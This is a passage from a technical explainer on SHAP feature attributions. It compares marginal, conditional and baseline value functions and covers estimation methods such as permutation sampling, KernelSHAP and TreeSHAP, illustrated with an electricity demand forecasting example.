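This assumes that the expected value of each predictor is a linear function of the other, as it is for normally distributed data. The extra term disappears when $\rho=0$. It also disappears at inputs where $\beta_2x_1=\beta_1x_2$, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the point when they write that the two methods differ in every case except independence.

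Conditional SHAP spreads credit across correlated predictors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where every predictor has a mean of 0. Marginal SHAP gives the three predictors values of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third are correlated, conditional SHAP moves their values closer together, and by Rozenfeld's formula both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

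All three value functions appear in the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming that the predictors are independent, which gives the marginal value function. If the model is also linear, they can set the absent predictors to their averages, which is baseline SHAP with the average input as the baseline. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes independence, so it estimates marginal values even though the definition is conditional. Researchers have since disagreed about whether to correct the approximation or the definition.

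### Credit for a predictor the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each predictor is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. At the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two predictors must sum to 0.5.

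| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $x_1$ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of $x_2$ alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

In the marginal game, setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ at its usual mix of zeros and ones, so the expected output does not change. In the conditional game, $x_2=1$ implies that $x_1=1$ too. Knowing either thermometer's reading then changes the expected output by the same amount, so the one the model doesn't use gets half the credit.

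In Sundararajan and Najmi's $y^2$ model from the previous section, marginal SHAP likewise gives $y$ the full 22.5 and $x$ nothing, while conditional SHAP gives each half. The credit that conditional SHAP gives $x$ depends entirely on the one rare case in which both predictors equal 5. Suppose the data also contained an equally rare case with $x=5$ and $y=1$. The expected output given $x=5$ would then be 13 instead of 25, and the share of $x$ would fall from 11.25 to 5.25, even though the model and the prediction would be the same.

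A predictor's conditional SHAP value can fall when increasing that predictor raises the model's output. In another of their examples, the model is $100x+y$, and the data consist of three equally common cases: $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $x$ is always 1 when $y=0$, so the expected output is high, whereas $x$ can be 0 or 1 when $y=1$. The marginal SHAP value of $y$ rises from −0.67 to 0.33, the same increase as in the output.

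Sparse data cause a further problem when one estimates the conditional expectation by averaging forecasts over all observations that exactly match the values of the present predictors. If each value in the input occurs nowhere else in the data, the only match is the input itself. The first predictor to join then moves the expected forecast from $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ to $f(x)$, and the others add nothing. Each of the $n$ predictors comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so each gets $\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big)/n$, regardless of the model. This could easily happen with temperatures recorded to a hundredth of a degree.

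Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model with nonzero coefficients for only three of ten predictors. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to the seven unused predictors. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten predictors got identical attributions. Counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on the tolerance. Other estimators, which the next section covers, avoid this weakness of matching by modelling how the predictors vary together. But better estimation doesn't remove the credit for unused predictors, because that credit follows from the definition of conditional SHAP.

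### Forecasts for days that cannot happen

Marginal SHAP assigns an attribution of exactly zero to a predictor the model doesn't use. To do so, it runs the model on off-distribution inputs, meaning combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In the thermometer example, it needs the model's output for $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, although the two readings always match.

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, two predictors are independent and normally distributed, and a third is their product. Suppose the input is $(2,3,6)$ and only the first two predictors are present. Marginal SHAP keeps the 2 and the 3 but takes the third value from another observation, so it may run the model on the impossible input $(2,3,-1)$. In Rozenfeld's example, the predictors are age and possession of a driving licence, and marginal SHAP can create licence holders who are too young to drive. A demand model with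 seven separate weekday columns has the same problem if each column is its own player. Marginal SHAP can keep the Monday column from a Monday and take the other six from a Tuesday, which marks the input as both days.

The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's output for them can make an explanation unrepresentative of how the model forecasts real days.

The two thermometers always give matching readings, so the model $11x_1-10x_2$ gives the same output as the model $x_1$ for every observation in the data. At $(1,1)$, marginal SHAP attributes 5.5 and −5 to the two readings in the first model, but 0.5 and 0 in the second. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.25 to each reading in both models, because it only uses readings that match. Much of the dispute is about whether two models that agree on all real data should get the same explanation.

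### Adding a copy of a predictor

With conditional SHAP, the shares also depend on which predictors one includes in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with an exact copy. Start with two players, $A$ and $B$. Player $A$ joins first in half of the orders and after $B$ in the other half, so

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,v(A)+\tfrac12\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big].$$

Now add a predictor $C$ that always equals $B$. Anyone who knows $B$ learns nothing from $C$, and the reverse, so $v(B)=v(C)=v(BC)$ and $v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC)$. Player $A$ now joins first in only a third of the orders. In the other two thirds, $B$ or $C$ or both are already there, and it makes no difference which:

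$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,v(A)+\tfrac23\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big].$$

Player $B$ adds something only when it arrives before $C$. It comes first in a third of the orders and between $A$ and $C$ in a sixth. The same holds for $C$, which gives

$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\,v(B)+\tfrac16\big[v(AB)-v(A)\big].$$

Suppose the forecaster on the hot humid day has a second humidity sensor that always gives the same reading as the first. In the conditional game, temperature adds 21 megawatts alone and 8 once the humidity is known, so its share falls from 14.5 to $21/3+2\cdot8/3\approx12.3$. The humidity sensors get about 7.3 each, or 14.7 together, up from 12.5 with one sensor. Humidity now has a larger share than temperature, although the second sensor added no information and left the forecast unchanged.

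Adding a copy of one predictor can also raise the shares of the others. In the earlier game between temperature and weekday, weekday adds 10 alone and 15 after temperature, so a copy of temperature raises weekday's share from 12.5 to 13.3. A copy of predictor $B$ leaves the share of predictor $A$ unchanged only if $A$ adds the same amount with and without $B$.

Marginal SHAP does not have this problem if the model ignores the second sensor. That sensor then gets 0, and the other shares stay at 16 and 11. If the model uses both sensors, their marginal shares depend on how much the trained model happens to rely on each.

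The effect also occurs when the new predictor is only similar to the old ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model. Conditional SHAP attributed some of the prediction to body mass index, and the other predictors became relatively less important.

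Kumar and colleagues worry about what this means for fairness audits. An audit that includes both a sensitive attribute and a perfect stand-in for it will produce different numbers from one that includes only the attribute, even for the same model. Treating exact copies as a single player solves the problem, but it is much less clear whether to merge two sensors with a correlation of 0.9.

### The case for each choice

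Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP with an argument about causes. They distinguish the temperature outdoors from the number that someone enters into the model. Outdoors, heat and humidity go together. In the model's input, one can set the temperature to "hot" and leave the humidity alone. In the causal notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ means setting a value instead of observing it, the expected output after such a change is

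$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is the marginal expectation. The equation holds whatever the causal relation between heat and humidity in the real atmosphere, because the inputs of a program affect its output and not each other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong, so researchers who try to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately are improving the wrong quantity.

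Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They measure how far each method's values are from $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, a predictor's coefficient times its deviation from its mean, and find that marginal SHAP comes closer. But for a linear model this target is the marginal SHAP value, so the experiments measure how much the two methods differ and cannot show which one is right.

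Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead kept the conditional definition and developed better ways to estimate it. The *shapr* package is based on their approach, and Jullum and colleagues warn that marginal SHAP values can lead to misleading conclusions when predictors are highly dependent. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) also argue for conditional SHAP. They argue that explanations based on inputs outside the data manifold, the region of inputs that actually occur, can be incorrect, or unintelligible when there are many predictors, and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes.

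A lender's model might use postcode but not ethnicity. Marginal SHAP then gives ethnicity 0. Conditional SHAP gives it credit if ethnicity helps to predict the postcode, which could alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same behaviour may lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model takes ethnicity as an input. A nonzero conditional value only means that knowing the applicant's ethnicity changes what one should expect the model to output, and it doesn't explain why. Chen, Janizek and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins for a sensitive attribute.

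Sundararajan and Najmi themselves prefer a fixed baseline. They want axioms that apply to the model, not just to the game, and they prove that baseline SHAP is the only method that satisfies a particular set of them. Besides local accuracy, linearity and symmetry, the set requires that

- predictors the model never uses get zero,
- changing a predictor's units or zero point has no effect, and
- if the output never falls as a predictor rises, that predictor's attribution doesn't fall either.

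The conditional values in the $100x+y$ example violate the last of these.

The theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as an advantage because users can choose one that fits the purpose of the explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant can ask for a comparison with someone the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. A grid operator could use yesterday's inputs as the baseline and divide the change in the forecast since yesterday among the predictors.

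The choice of baseline is arbitrary when there is no natural comparison. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male gets an attribution of 0 or −10, depending on whether the data encode men as 0 or as 1, because the baseline is zero either way. Using averages as the baseline avoids this problem, but averaging a yes-or-no holiday variable gives a day that is partly a holiday. A fixed baseline can also still produce off-distribution inputs, because it mixes baseline values with values from the case being explained.

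### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on what one wants to explain, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". They support each claim with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub to predict default. They then set each applicant's predictors to their average values one at a time, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because the log odds they measured are a linear function of the predictors, so a predictor's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when it is set to its average.

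In the second experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on only 40 of the genes, chosen at random. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one or a few predictors from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP rankings recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP rankings, because conditional SHAP gave some of the credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model can make conditional SHAP unnecessary.

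The two slogans are also overstated. A model that always forecasts 70 megawatts gives every predictor a conditional SHAP value of 0, whatever drives demand in the data. Conditional SHAP describes how informative a predictor is about this model's forecasts, so it reflects the data only as far as the model has captured them. (A later section covers when SHAP values can identify real causes.) Marginal SHAP is true to the model's formula, including its output for impossible days. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves on real days may consider $11x_1-10x_2$ and $x_1$ the same model.

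Work since 2024 still disputes this compromise. Rozenfeld rejects it and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. If heat causes humidity, Rozenfeld argues, temperature should get credit for everything it adds on its own, which is 21 megawatts on the hot humid day, and humidity should get only the remaining 6. If humidity causes heat, humidity should get 19 and temperature 8. Averaging the two cases gives 14.5 for temperature and 12.5 for humidity, which are exactly the conditional SHAP values. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation in both directions at once.

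The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the shares are read as causal effects. Averaging over the two orders in which somebody might learn the temperature and the humidity gives the same numbers without any causal claim. Rozenfeld's argument is therefore strong against using conditional SHAP to explain how a model produced its output, but weak against using it to measure information. Rozenfeld also considers the off-distribution inputs of marginal SHAP a practical problem that can be at least partly fixed, but leaves the fix to a later paper. Collecting more data would help with rare combinations of inputs, but not with impossible ones.

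Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, criticizes both methods. In Lu's example, a language model classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and SHAP values from either kind of sampling often rank "plot" and "but" incorrectly. Lu attributes the errors to the replacement words, which can themselves influence the output. In the similar sentence "plot is fun but brief", changing "plot" to "practice" raises the probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51. Lu therefore proposes replacing absent words with ones that carry no information about the output. The evidence is limited because the ranking treated as correct came from a set of candidates that language researchers had suggested.

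Other researchers have looked for a compromise. Blöbaum and Minorics, who had argued for marginal SHAP together with Janzing, later acknowledged that it can depend on model behaviour that is irrelevant in practice. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed restricting its model evaluations to the region where the model is valid, which requires deciding where that region ends. They still object that conditional methods depend too heavily on the data distribution. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* derives a different value function from a new set of axioms meant to respect both the model and the data. Neither proposal has replaced marginal or conditional SHAP.

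Recent papers disagree on which method is the usual one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the arguments for both and mainly uses conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values "standard" and leaves marginal ones aside. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal value function by default, and much recent methodological work has adopted it too.

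Two analysts can therefore explain the same forecast with different software and get different results, even though neither made a mistake. For the hot humid day, one would report 16 megawatts for temperature and 11 for humidity, and the other would report 14.5 and 12.5. If both then included the second humidity sensor, which the model ignores, they would disagree about whether heat or humidity contributed more.

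## How SHAP values are computed and how large the errors are

The hot humid day example had two predictors and therefore four coalitions. Each additional predictor doubles that number, so a demand model with 20 predictors has 1,048,576 coalitions. Each coalition's value is an average over background data, so with 200 background observations, computing exact SHAP values for one forecast would take about 210 million model runs.

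Most software estimates SHAP values from a small sample of the coalitions. Tree ensembles allow a shortcut that avoids sampling. Conditional SHAP adds a separate problem, because it requires first estimating how the predictors depend on each other.

### Sampling the joining orders

Permutation sampling runs the naive algorithm described earlier on a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. For each order, it starts with every predictor absent, adds the predictors one at a time and records the change in coalition value at each step. It then averages each predictor's changes across the orders. With 20 predictors, one order requires 21 coalition values. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over the random draws of orders. Their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. If temperature's contribution has a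 standard deviation of 20 megawatts across orders, 100 independent orders give a standard error of 2 megawatts, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

The shares add up to the right total from the very first order. Write $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ for the predictors in the order they join. The recorded changes sum to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[v(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_j\})-v(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{j-1}\})\Big]=v(N)-v(\varnothing),$$

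because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging over several orders preserves the sum. In the game between temperature and weekday, the single order that starts with temperature gives 15 megawatts to each predictor. The sum of 30 is correct, although the Shapley values are 17.5 and 12.5. SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, a guide to the software, accordingly describes its values as approximate but their sum as exact. A check that the attributions add up to the forecast therefore cannot reveal that someone sampled too few orders.

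### Pairing each order with its reverse

The permutation method in the shap package runs through each order of predictors forwards and then backwards, according to SHAP's documentation. This helps with interactions, such as the 5 megawatts that appear only when temperature and weekday are both present. Whichever of the two joins second gets all 5. If temperature joins second in one pass, weekday joins second in the other, so averaging the two passes gives each predictor 2.5, as the Shapley value does. A predictor's separate effect is the same in every order, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

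If a game contains only separate effects and interactions between two players, averaging each player's contribution over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved this in *Shapley Values* after finding the claim unproved in the software's manual. With 20 predictors, the two orders require only 40 different coalition values.

Averaging an order and its reverse is no longer exact when three predictors interact. Suppose the model adds 6 megawatts to its forecast only on hot, humid weekdays. In any order, the last of the three predictors is credited with all 6. The average therefore credits 3 megawatts each to the first and last predictors and none to the middle one, while the Shapley value is 2 for each.

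Pairing still reduces the error here. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a pure three-player interaction, an estimate from an order and its reverse has half the variance of an estimate from two independent orders. One intuition is that the second pass differs from the first as much as possible, since, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues note, reversing an order produces the maximum number of inversions (swapped pairs).

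Mayer and Wüthrich show how far off a single pair can be. In their example with five players, players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while players 3, 4 and 5 have a three-way interaction:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 | −0.726 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 | −0.726 |

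The estimate for player 4 is almost two and a half times the true value, and players 4 and 5 are in the wrong order. The first two players' values are exact because their contributions do not depend on the other three players.

The condition on interactions applies to the game, so whether it holds depends on the value function as well as the model. If the trees in an ensemble split at most twice on any path, neither the model nor its marginal game has interactions among three predictors. The conditional game can still have them, because any present predictor may carry information about any absent one.

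### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from the original SHAP paper, treats each coalition as a data point in a regression. The inputs are the switches that show which predictors are present, and the target is the coalition's value. The algorithm looks for the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\subsetneq N}k(n,|S|)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2
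\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N).$$

The weights come from the Shapley kernel:

$$k(n,s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With four predictors, a coalition of one gets a weight of $3/(4\cdot1\cdot3)=0.25$, a coalition of two gets $3/(6\cdot2\cdot2)=0.125$, and a coalition of three gets 0.25 again. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match them exactly. The *shapr* package uses a weight of one million instead. The difference in weights grows quickly with the number of predictors. With 20, a coalition of one gets about 48,600 times the weight of a coalition of ten. LIME uses a similar regression with different weights.

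In the temperature and weekday game, the two single-player coalitions have equal weights. Without the constraint, the regression would set $\phi_T=15$ and $\phi_W=10$, but these sum to 25 and the constraint requires 30. Adding 2.5 to each makes up the missing 5 with the smallest squared error, which gives 17.5 and 12.5. With all coalitions included, the regression yields the exact Shapley values for any number of players.

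In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. According to SHAP's documentation, it re-evaluates the model by default for 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of predictors. This covers every coalition when there are at most 11 predictors. With 20 predictors, it covers 2,088 coalitions, or 0.2 percent of them. The constraint again guarantees that the shares add up to the right total, even if the individual shares are inaccurate.

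Pairing helps here too, by including the complement of each sampled coalition. If temperature and weekday are present in one coalition and the other predictors are absent, the next coalition reverses this. Researchers had long known that pairing works well but had no general explanation until *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026). The paper proves that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of predictors, provided the sample is large enough to fit that larger regression. Pairing therefore accounts for all two-way interactions without estimating them.

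Improving on this requires adding three-way interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues did so on 15 test games and got the most accurate estimates on several datasets with 8 to 30 predictors. But a regression with all interactions of up to three predictors has 1,350 unknowns for 20 predictors and more than 170,000 for 101, far above the 20,000 coalitions they allowed. With 60 or more predictors, they could include only a few three-way terms, and the gains were modest.

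Neither permutation sampling nor KernelSHAP is better in every case. If some predictors do not interact with the rest, permutation sampling gives that group the right total after a single order, while KernelSHAP does not. In a ten-player example, Mayer and Wüthrich also found smaller errors per sample for paired permutation sampling. But each paired permutation sample takes 20 evaluations of the value function, compared with two for KernelSHAP, and they favoured KernelSHAP after adjusting for this difference.

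### TreeSHAP's two versions

A tree's output for a coalition depends only on which leaf the input reaches, and a tree has far fewer leaves than there are coalitions. TreeSHAP uses this to calculate the shares leaf by leaf.

The interventional version compares the input with one background observation at a time. For a given leaf, let $a$ be the number of predictors for which only the explained input meets the conditions on the path, and $b$ the number for which only the background observation does. If both meet the conditions, the predictor makes no difference, and if neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise a coalition reaches it exactly when all $a$ predictors are present and all $b$ are absent. If the leaf's output is $c$, counting the joining orders gives

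$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,c\quad\text{to each of the } a \text{ predictors, and}\quad-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,c\quad\text{to each of the } b.$$

Take a tree that reproduces the forecasts for hot and humid days, and compare the hot humid day with a cool dry one:

| Leaf | Output | Temperature's share | Humidity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and humid | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hot and dry | 70 | 35 | −35 |
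| Cool and humid | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| Cool and dry | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| Sum | | 30 | 20 |

To get marginal SHAP values, we average the baseline SHAP values from the previous section over all background observations and add them up across the trees of an ensemble. This introduces no error from sampling coalitions.

The path-dependent version needs no background data. At a split on an absent predictor, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training observations that went down each. This is meant to approximate conditional SHAP, but the counts reflect only the splits higher up in the tree and ignore present predictors that the tree splits on further down.

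The same example shows how much this matters. Suppose the tree asks about temperature first. If only the temperature is known, the algorithm goes to the hot branch, where 80 percent of the training days were humid, and gets 94 megawatts, the correct conditional value. If only the humidity is known, it reaches the temperature question first and splits it 50 to 50, although 80 percent of humid days are hot. The result is 80 megawatts, which is the marginal value, instead of 92. A tree that asks about humidity first makes the opposite mistake:

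| Method | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional SHAP | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Path-dependent, temperature first | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Path-dependent, humidity first | 10 | 17 |

Both trees give the same forecast for every input, so this is a small example of the dependence on tree structure that Filom demonstrated. Jullum and colleagues warn that path-dependent values are often severely biased estimates of conditional SHAP values. Mayer and Wüthrich describe TreeSHAP in general as conditional, but only the path-dependent version was meant to estimate conditional values.

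Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the shap package has defaulted to "auto". According to its documentation, this setting selects the interventional version of TreeSHAP if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Adding or omitting background data therefore changes the value function as well as the computation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reported the same behaviour when users supplied a reference dataset. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent version by default, so anyone reporting TreeSHAP values should state the version.

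### Which models allow exact computation

For linear models, marginal SHAP has the simple formula given earlier, and for trees, TreeSHAP runs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the predictors are independent, computing SHAP values exactly is about as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for a linear model or a tree, but for logistic regression it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. No known algorithm for such problems stays fast as the number of predictors grows.

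Dependence among predictors makes conditional SHAP values harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the computation can be intractable even for a trivial model if the predictors all depend on one common variable.

In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues found that marginal and baseline SHAP are often easier to compute. Both can be computed in polynomial time for several kinds of models, including decision trees, even when the data follow a hidden Markov model, a standard description of series driven by an unobserved state. But computing them remains intractable for many neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, whose votes, unlike sums, cannot be split into one game per tree. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), Marzouk, Bassan and Katz showed that width matters more than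 depth for neural networks with binary weights and signals. Exact computation is feasible if the width is fixed, but otherwise can be hard even for shallow networks.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the squared error of a forecast, rather than the forecast itself, among the inputs. For a linear model with fixed baseline values, averaging each input's contribution over one ordering of the inputs and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values, because each term in the expanded squared error involves at most two inputs.

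The hardness results apply to the worst case as the number of predictors grows. They do not rule out evaluating every coalition when there are few players, as Hertel and colleagues did, or getting good approximations by sampling.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

The data rarely contain enough exact matches to estimate conditional SHAP by simply averaging over them. Jullum and colleagues divide the other estimation methods into two families.

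The first simulates values for the absent predictors and averages the model's forecasts over them. The *Gaussian* approach assumes that all predictors jointly follow a normal distribution. Suppose two weather stations each have a mean temperature of 12 °C, a standard deviation of 8 °C and a correlation of 0.9. If the first station reads 20 °C, the approach draws the second station's temperature from a normal distribution with mean 19.2 °C and standard deviation 3.5 °C. The *copula* approach relaxes this assumption by allowing individual predictors to have skewed distributions. It uses ranks to convert each predictor to a normal scale, models the dependence between predictors on that scale, and converts the simulated values back.

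The *empirical* approach instead reuses training observations, giving more weight to those that resemble the known predictor values. *Generative* approaches learn from the data how the predictors depend on one another. One fits a decision tree for each coalition and samples from the matching leaf, while another, called VAEAC, trains a single neural network to fill in any set of missing predictors.

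The second family uses regression instead of simulation. The conditional expectation is the prediction of $f(X)$ from $X_S$ that minimizes expected squared error, so it can be estimated by training a new model to predict the original model's forecasts from only the predictors in $S$. *Separate* regression trains one model per coalition, or 254 models for eight predictors. *Surrogate* regression trains a single model for all coalitions on copies of the data with different predictors masked. With 1,000 observations, its training set has 254,000 rows for eight predictors and 65.5 million for 16.

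Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, tested these approaches on simulated data with eight normally distributed predictors, setting the correlation between neighbouring predictors to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate the true Shapley values. The Gaussian and copula approaches, whose assumptions were correct, did best in most settings with correlated predictors. Assuming independence worked well at a correlation of 0 but was often the worst choice at 0.9. When they switched to skewed, heavy-tailed data, the Gaussian approach no longer did best, and VAEAC generally came second to a method built for that distribution.

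With real data the true SHAP values are unknown. Olsen and colleagues therefore scored each approach by the mean squared difference between the full forecast and the estimated coalition values. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would not score zero, because some coalitions contain too little information to recover the forecast. The table shows part of their results for a model of the age of abalone, a shellfish, and a model of wine quality:

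| Approach | Score, abalone (7 predictors) | Score, wine (11 predictors) | Computing time, wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.67 | 0.145 | 3 h 57 min |
| Empirical | 1.54 | 0.088 | 2 h 33 min |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.118 | 4 h 8 min |
| Copula | 1.22 | 0.107 | 4 h 54 min |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.093 | 6 h 10 min |
| Separate projection pursuit regression | 1.17 | 0.129 | 25 min |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.071 | 9 h 21 min |

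The abalone measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, which explains why the method that assumes independent features scores so badly. The score treats conditional SHAP values as the target, so a bad score is not a reason to reject that method when the goal is marginal values. The abalone model was a projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the predictors, and the wine model was a random forest. In both cases, a regression of the same type as the model had the best score.

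Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend a Gaussian or copula approach if its assumptions are nearly right. Otherwise, they suggest a generative approach or separate regressions of the same form as the forecasting model. Separate regressions can also be faster. In one simulation, the Gaussian approach took about nine seconds per explanation, while separate projection pursuit regressions trained in under two minutes and then explained all 250 predictions in less than a second. But separate regressions become impractical with many predictors, so they then suggest surrogate regression, VAEAC or grouping the predictors. For a census dataset with 14 predictors, the most accurate approach took 35 days of processor time.

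### Three errors that need different checks

The error from sampling too few coalitions is the easiest to measure. Repeating the calculation with a different random seed shows how much the values change, and some packages report standard errors. *shapr* keeps adding coalitions until the largest standard error is a small fraction of the range of the SHAP values, with a suggested threshold of 1 percent. If a forecast's SHAP values run from −200 to 300 megawatts, this threshold permits a standard error of 5 megawatts. That is negligible for the top predictors, but an estimated SHAP value of 3 megawatts could easily have the wrong sign.

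Better sampling can considerably reduce the computation KernelSHAP needs. Jullum and colleagues report that they matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5 to 50 percent as many coalitions by sampling coalitions in pairs and correcting their weights for chance repetitions.

Too little background data causes an error that evaluating every coalition does not remove. The R function *permshap* calculates exact values for up to eight predictors, but according to its documentation they are exact only "with respect to the selected background data". The same is true of interventional TreeSHAP.

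On the hot humid day, temperature's marginal SHAP value of 16 megawatts is an average of baseline values that range from 0 to 40 megawatts, with a standard deviation of about 16. The SHAP value's standard error is therefore about 1.6 megawatts with 100 randomly chosen background days and about 0.5 with 1,000. The base value also varies with the sample, so the base value and the attributions still add up to the prediction.

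Recommendations for the size of the background sample differ. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random observations for TreeSHAP, while RDocumentation suggests up to 500 training rows for two R functions. For KernelSHAP, SHAP's documentation advises using the whole training set for small problems, and either a single reference value or cluster averages for larger ones. Using a single reference value saves time, but it replaces marginal SHAP with baseline SHAP.

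How the observations are chosen matters as much as how many there are. A hundred consecutive hours cover about four days, so they represent a year of demand poorly. Software may also use fewer observations than the user supplied. The shap package has logged a message when this happens since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

A poor model of the predictors' dependence affects only conditional SHAP, and using more coalitions or more simulated values will not correct the error. Suppose 80 percent of hot days are humid and 80 percent of humid days are hot, but an estimator gives 65 percent for both. Temperature then gets 15.25 megawatts instead of 14.5, and humidity gets 11.75 instead of 12.5. The total is still 27, and repeating the calculation with a new seed gives the same wrong answer.

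The score that Olsen and colleagues used can help to choose between estimators, but it cannot show how close the best one is to the truth, because the lowest achievable score is unknown. It also assesses the coalition values rather than the SHAP values, and errors in the coalition values may partly cancel when they are combined into SHAP values. In the simulations, though, approaches with better scores also tended to have more accurate SHAP values. For a real forecasting model, comparing the SHAP values from two estimators with similar scores gives at least a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the two estimators rank the predictors differently, the standard errors from coalition sampling understate the ranking's uncertainty.

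## What a single number per predictor hides in a nonlinear model

One number per predictor cannot fully describe how a nonlinear model arrives at a forecast, even when the predictors are independent and marginal and conditional SHAP therefore agree. On the hot weekday, the 17.5 megawatts attributed to temperature and the 12.5 attributed to weekday each include half of the 5 megawatts that appear only when both are present.

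The model $40+35T+25W$ has no interaction. Like the original demand model, it averages 70 megawatts and forecasts 100 for a hot weekday, with the same SHAP values for that day. The two models therefore can't be told apart by those values, even though heat always adds 35 megawatts in this model and adds 40 on weekdays and 20 at weekends in the original.

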